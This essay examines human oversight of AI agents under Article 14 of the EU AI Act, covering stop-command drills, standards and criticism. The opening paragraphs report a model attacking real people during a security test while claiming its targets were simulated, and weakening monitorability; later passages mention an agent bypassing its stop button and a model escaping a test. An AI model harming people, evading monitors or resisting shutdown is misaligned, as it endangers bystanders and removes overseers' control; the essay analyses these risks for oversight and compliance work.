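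It would be risky to dismiss bad test results on the grounds that the model may have thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an earlier model, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

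A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also become harder to detect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that help monitors catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If a future model mentions tests less often than today's models do, it may suspect them less often or just write down its suspicions less often.

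The company that uses the invoice agent can pause it during ordinary work, which laboratories often cannot do. Such a pause is real, so the model has no simulation to detect. One pause each working day, at varying times, would cost little and produce about 20 results a month. If all 20 succeed, a failure rate of up to 14% remains plausible. After 250 successful pauses, or about a year, that limit falls to 1.2%. But if the provider updates the model every month, the count restarts each time and never reaches 250. Such drills alone therefore cannot establish that the model will accept a stop command.

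## Meeting the human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will require providers that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union to show that people can oversee those systems effectively. A test log of successful stops is part of the evidence. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this article, according to *Article 14*, an online edition of its text.

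### Which systems the duty covers

An AI system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended use, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or helping to decide asylum claims. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the Annex III rules, unless they profile people.

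Paying suppliers is not on the list, so Article 14 does not cover the invoice agent. If the company also sold to private customers and used the agent to decide who may pay in instalments, the agent would be high-risk in that role, because assessing an individual's creditworthiness is on the list. It would not be high-risk if it only looked for financial fraud, which the Act exempts, or rated other companies. If the company added the credit function on its own initiative, the company would also become the provider under Article 25 and have to meet Article 14 itself.

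The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026. They are meant to help companies find out whether Article 14 applies to them. ETUC reported that three workshops in December 2025 would collect material for these guidelines. Article 96 provides for separate guidelines on how to comply.

Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Since the 2026 amendments, it does not apply directly to machinery either. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit individual duties, including human oversight, where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

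### When the duty starts

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give delays in preparing standards and appointing national authorities as reasons.

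Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers therefore have an incentive to launch early and change the design as little as possible.

The exemption is less clear for an agent whose language model the provider replaces every few months. A new model can change how the agent responds to a stop command even if the interface stays the same, so it would be sensible to treat a replacement as a significant change, but not a minor edit such as correcting a spelling mistake in the menu.

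### What the provider has to make possible

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For the credit function, such a risk might be that the agent refuses customers because of their nationality. Foreseeable misuse would include staff confirming every refusal without reading it.

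Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, whether the provider builds them in or leaves them for the deployer to implement.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. A credit clerk would need to know, for example, that the agent is unreliable for customers who have recently moved to the country.
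- They remain aware of automation bias.
- They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 is of little use to a clerk who does not know whether it is a percentage, a rank or a probability of default.
- They can decide not to use the system in a given situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can intervene in its operation or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

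The three verbs in the fourth item, "disregard", "override" and "reverse", require different functions. To disregard a score, the clerk needs a way to decide the application without it, so the software must not require a score before it opens the file. To override a refusal, the clerk needs a control point where they can replace the agent's answer with their own. Reversal comes after the refusal has taken effect. The clerk can approve the instalments a week later, but by then the customer may have bought the washing machine elsewhere, and a record of the refusal may have reached other lenders. As with payments, the provider should identify the outputs that nobody can fully reverse and have a person check them first.

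### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport.

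The word "separately" makes a large difference. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply copies it half the time, the share rises to 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%. The check also has a cost. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will lose 19% of them. (All these figures are invented.)

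A recital allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same recital, it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. This limits paperwork, but the log does not show that the second reviewer looked at the faces.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a wide exception, because police and border authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems and can do the most harm with a false match, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed. For police searches of recorded material, Article 26 provides a weaker safeguard: the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

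### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but not the condition that overseers have fitting intentions. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

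A deployer must also follow the instructions for use and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. VDE lists both as oversight tasks for the deployer, along with suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. If the company had reason to think its credit function was endangering people's rights even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using the function and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

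The deployer also has more administrative duties. It must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months, tell employees before using a high-risk system at work, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. For credit scoring, Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, including a description of how the deployer carries out human oversight. Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

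The 2026 amendments softened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require all providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now support the development of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence that Article 26 requires, so the change mainly affects staff who use other systems, such as the clerks who work with the ordinary invoice agent.

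### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Article 14 does not specify how fast a stop button has to work or what a clerk's training should contain. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC, describes technical standards as defining how to meet such requirements in practice. A standard gains legal effect under the Act in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on particular requirements.
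2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft and opens it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
3. The Commission assesses whether the text covers the legal requirements. An annex, usually called Annex Z, matches the standard's clauses with the law.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but not any others. They can still show that a particular system breaks the law. Providers may meet the Act in another way, but they must then justify their own solution.

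A provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III may assess its own system if it fully applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it generally needs an independent body to do the assessment. Providers of most other Annex III systems assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards, so for them the main advantage of applying the standards is legal certainty.

An ISO/IEC text gives no presumption of conformity by itself, because the Commission has neither requested it for this purpose nor cited it in the Official Journal. Adopting it as a European standard is not enough either. In November 2025, JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, out for direct adoption. But ETUC reported that it did not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, so the committee wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. On 19 October 2026, the Commission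 announced that it had cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

TS 8200 can still help a provider with its technical documentation. If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, this documentation must describe the solutions it chose and list the other standards and specifications it used. The provider could include a record of the twenty stop-command tests, organised by TS 8200's states and control points. An authority would have to judge this evidence on its merits.

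### How oversight got its own European draft

JTC 21 bases its work on international texts where it can, to limit divergence and save time. For logging, it lets ISO/IEC lead. But in 2024 it declined to work jointly with ISO/IEC on its standards for risk management and trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness project included human oversight. The only reason ETUC gives is the "specificities of the European context".

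ISO/IEC's risk standards and the AI Act probably differ because they serve different purposes. The standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act protects people who may have no connection with the organisation. For example, a credit system that wrongly refuses 200 applicants may cost the lender almost nothing. The Act also divides duties between providers and deployers, which the standards do not have to do because they are guidance for all kinds of organisation worldwide.

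The European text on human oversight was originally included in a larger draft, prEN 18229-1, which also covered logging and transparency. ETUC expected that draft to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026. The committee then split the work, and on 11 March 2026 it approved a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging. The title of Part 3 no longer mentions transparency, and DIN lists it as a project on human oversight alone, begun on 29 May.

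The German enquiry on prEN 18229-3 closed on 7 October 2026, and no result was public in early December. The draft therefore does not yet create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, described all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still under development. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

To speed up the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard. If this applies to Part 3, a requirement that a company reported as vague in September 2026 might be published unchanged.

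For EN 18286, about nine months passed between the end of the enquiry on 22 January 2026 and the announcement of its citation. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready in early July 2027, five months before the first deadline. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on one case and the Commission can send a text back. The Commission found so many shortcomings in a draft on cybersecurity that the drafting team had to rewrite it thoroughly.

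### Comparing the draft and TS 8200 with Article 14

The draft's official comparison of its clauses with the Act is in Annex ZA. The headings alone allow a rough comparison. The last column adds the closest idea from TS 8200's definitions and its two conditions of controllability.

| Article 14 | Draft prEN 18229-3 | Closest idea in TS 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Continuous monitoring (5.3.4), training material (5.6.2) | The system shows its states to a controller |
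| Remain aware of automation bias | Automation bias and human factors (5.5) | None |
| Interpret the output | Output interpretation support (5.6.1) | Observable characteristics, in part |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A heading for each (5.7.2 to 5.7.4) | Control points and state transitions |
| Intervene, or stop in a safe state | Safe state transition (5.7.5) | Safe state; the system carries out instructions |
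| Two people confirm an identification | Remote biometric identification (5.8) | None |

Clause 5.7 follows the Act's wording closely. DIN's table of contents shows separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing, so a provider could not easily treat one "reject" button as enough for all three. The clause has no separate headings for deciding not to use the system or for intervening without stopping it, although its general part may cover them.

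Clause 5.8 takes up about two of the draft's 29 pages, more than clause 5.7. Its first heading covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. The Act forbids the deployer to act on an unconfirmed match, and under the draft the software should apparently help enforce this, for example by hiding a match until two people have confirmed it. Other headings cover the reviewers' independence and competence, the interface and the documentation. The Act also requires the reviewers to have authority, but the clause has no heading for this. That makes sense in a standard mainly for providers, since only the deployer can give its staff authority.

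### What following TS 8200 would leave out

The most obvious gap is that TS 8200 allows the controller to be a machine, while Article 14 requires oversight by people. Suppose another AI model monitored the credit function and could stop it within a second. The system would be controllable under TS 8200, but it would not meet Article 14 unless a person could also monitor it and step in. The monitoring model could still help by raising alerts. Built-in constraints, which a recital to the Act mentions, would also supplement the person's oversight without replacing it.

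TS 8200 also offers little protection for fundamental rights. Its definition of a safe state refers to unwanted consequences in general. A careful designer could include discrimination among them, but the definition does not require this. A credit system could stop on command, show every state and hand over control smoothly while still treating applicants unfairly. Article 86 of the Act goes further by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This comes closer to Crick's third test, contestability, which has no equivalent in TS 8200.

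Like TS 8200's two conditions of controllability, Article 14 sets no response times. No single time limit would suit both credit decisions and surgical robots, but without any limit, a provider could call even a very slow stop "effective". The draft's clause on the reaction timeframe might close this gap if it requires the provider to set a time limit based on each risk and test the system against it.

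Article 14 also does not require anything like corrigibility. If the credit agent bypassed its stop button for any reason, it would no longer meet paragraph 4, but the article does not explicitly require the provider to test whether the agent would try to do so. For an agent that can start programs and write to its overseers, the provider should cover this possibility in its general risk management under Article 9.

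### Criticism of the duty

Legal scholars have criticised Article 14 as too vague. Johann Laux argued in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that it gave little guidance on how to achieve effective oversight and left developers' obligations underdefined. Words such as "effectively", "appropriate" and "commensurate" support this view, because two authorities could apply them to the same product and reach different conclusions.

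Defenders of this wording usually reply that EU product law deliberately has the legislator set the goal and leaves standards to supply details that would soon be out of date in a statute. This is a fair defence, but it means that the duty's effect depends largely on the quality of the standard. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would end up writing the real rules.

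The way these bodies work adds to the concern. DIN sells the draft on oversight from €105.20, so an affected borrower would have to pay to read the proposed rules. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have given two non-profit organisations access to four harmonised standards, because such standards form part of EU law. A separate complaint concerned who writes the AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the complainant had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups.

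The ombudsman closed this case on 25 November 2026, after a written reply from the European Commission (2026), and found no maladministration. But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission to improve transparency. Outside groups have had some influence. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, submitted documents on human oversight to JTC 21 in 2024, and consumer groups and trade unions attend the committee's meetings.

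A more basic objection is that the duty is unworkable because people often miss a machine's errors. The legislators took some account of this. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which nobody can do for a large neural network. The final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The provider must enable overseers to do certain things but need not guarantee that they will succeed. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after other measures, so a provider may not use it to excuse poor data or an inaccurate model.

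These replies make the duty feasible, but also easier to satisfy on paper. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the provision on automation bias because it requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, although its causes include the system's design and the working conditions of the deployer's staff. They question whether the Act should regulate the risk itself, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. Laux's earlier article suggested designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail, for example by making them justify their decisions or decide jointly. The two-person rule for biometric matches already requires joint decisions.

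The criticism that the duty is vague therefore seems stronger than the claim that it cannot work. An authority could make "effective" testable without setting the same figures for every provider. It could ask each provider to declare how quickly the human overseer must react and what share of errors they must catch for the remaining risk to be acceptable, then compare these figures with test results and the deployer's records.

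### Loss of control in general-purpose models

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, while the language models inside many of them fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose models. If a software company builds a credit agent on someone else's model, the software company has to meet Article 14, and the model's maker must give it documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. If the same company or group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, generally supervises the system.

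Article 55 places further duties on providers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 does not mention loss of control, but a recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider.

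The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is closer to corrigibility than anything in Article 14. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

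The code also uses "risk oversight" in a different sense from Article 14. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, providers must divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These are responsibilities within the company that makes the model, and they differ from the job of a person watching one agent at work.

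Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard could, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Act also sets no time limit for halting a model, so OpenAI chose its 35-second target itself.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The extent of its powers over work inside a laboratory may be disputed, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. A model that escapes during a test could fall under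 either provision, depending partly on whether its provider has already released it.

The model underlying an ordinary invoice agent may be subject to Article 55, but Article 14 does not apply to an agent that only pays suppliers, even if it could empty the company's account within hours. The company can still write the five abilities listed in Article 14 into its purchase contract.
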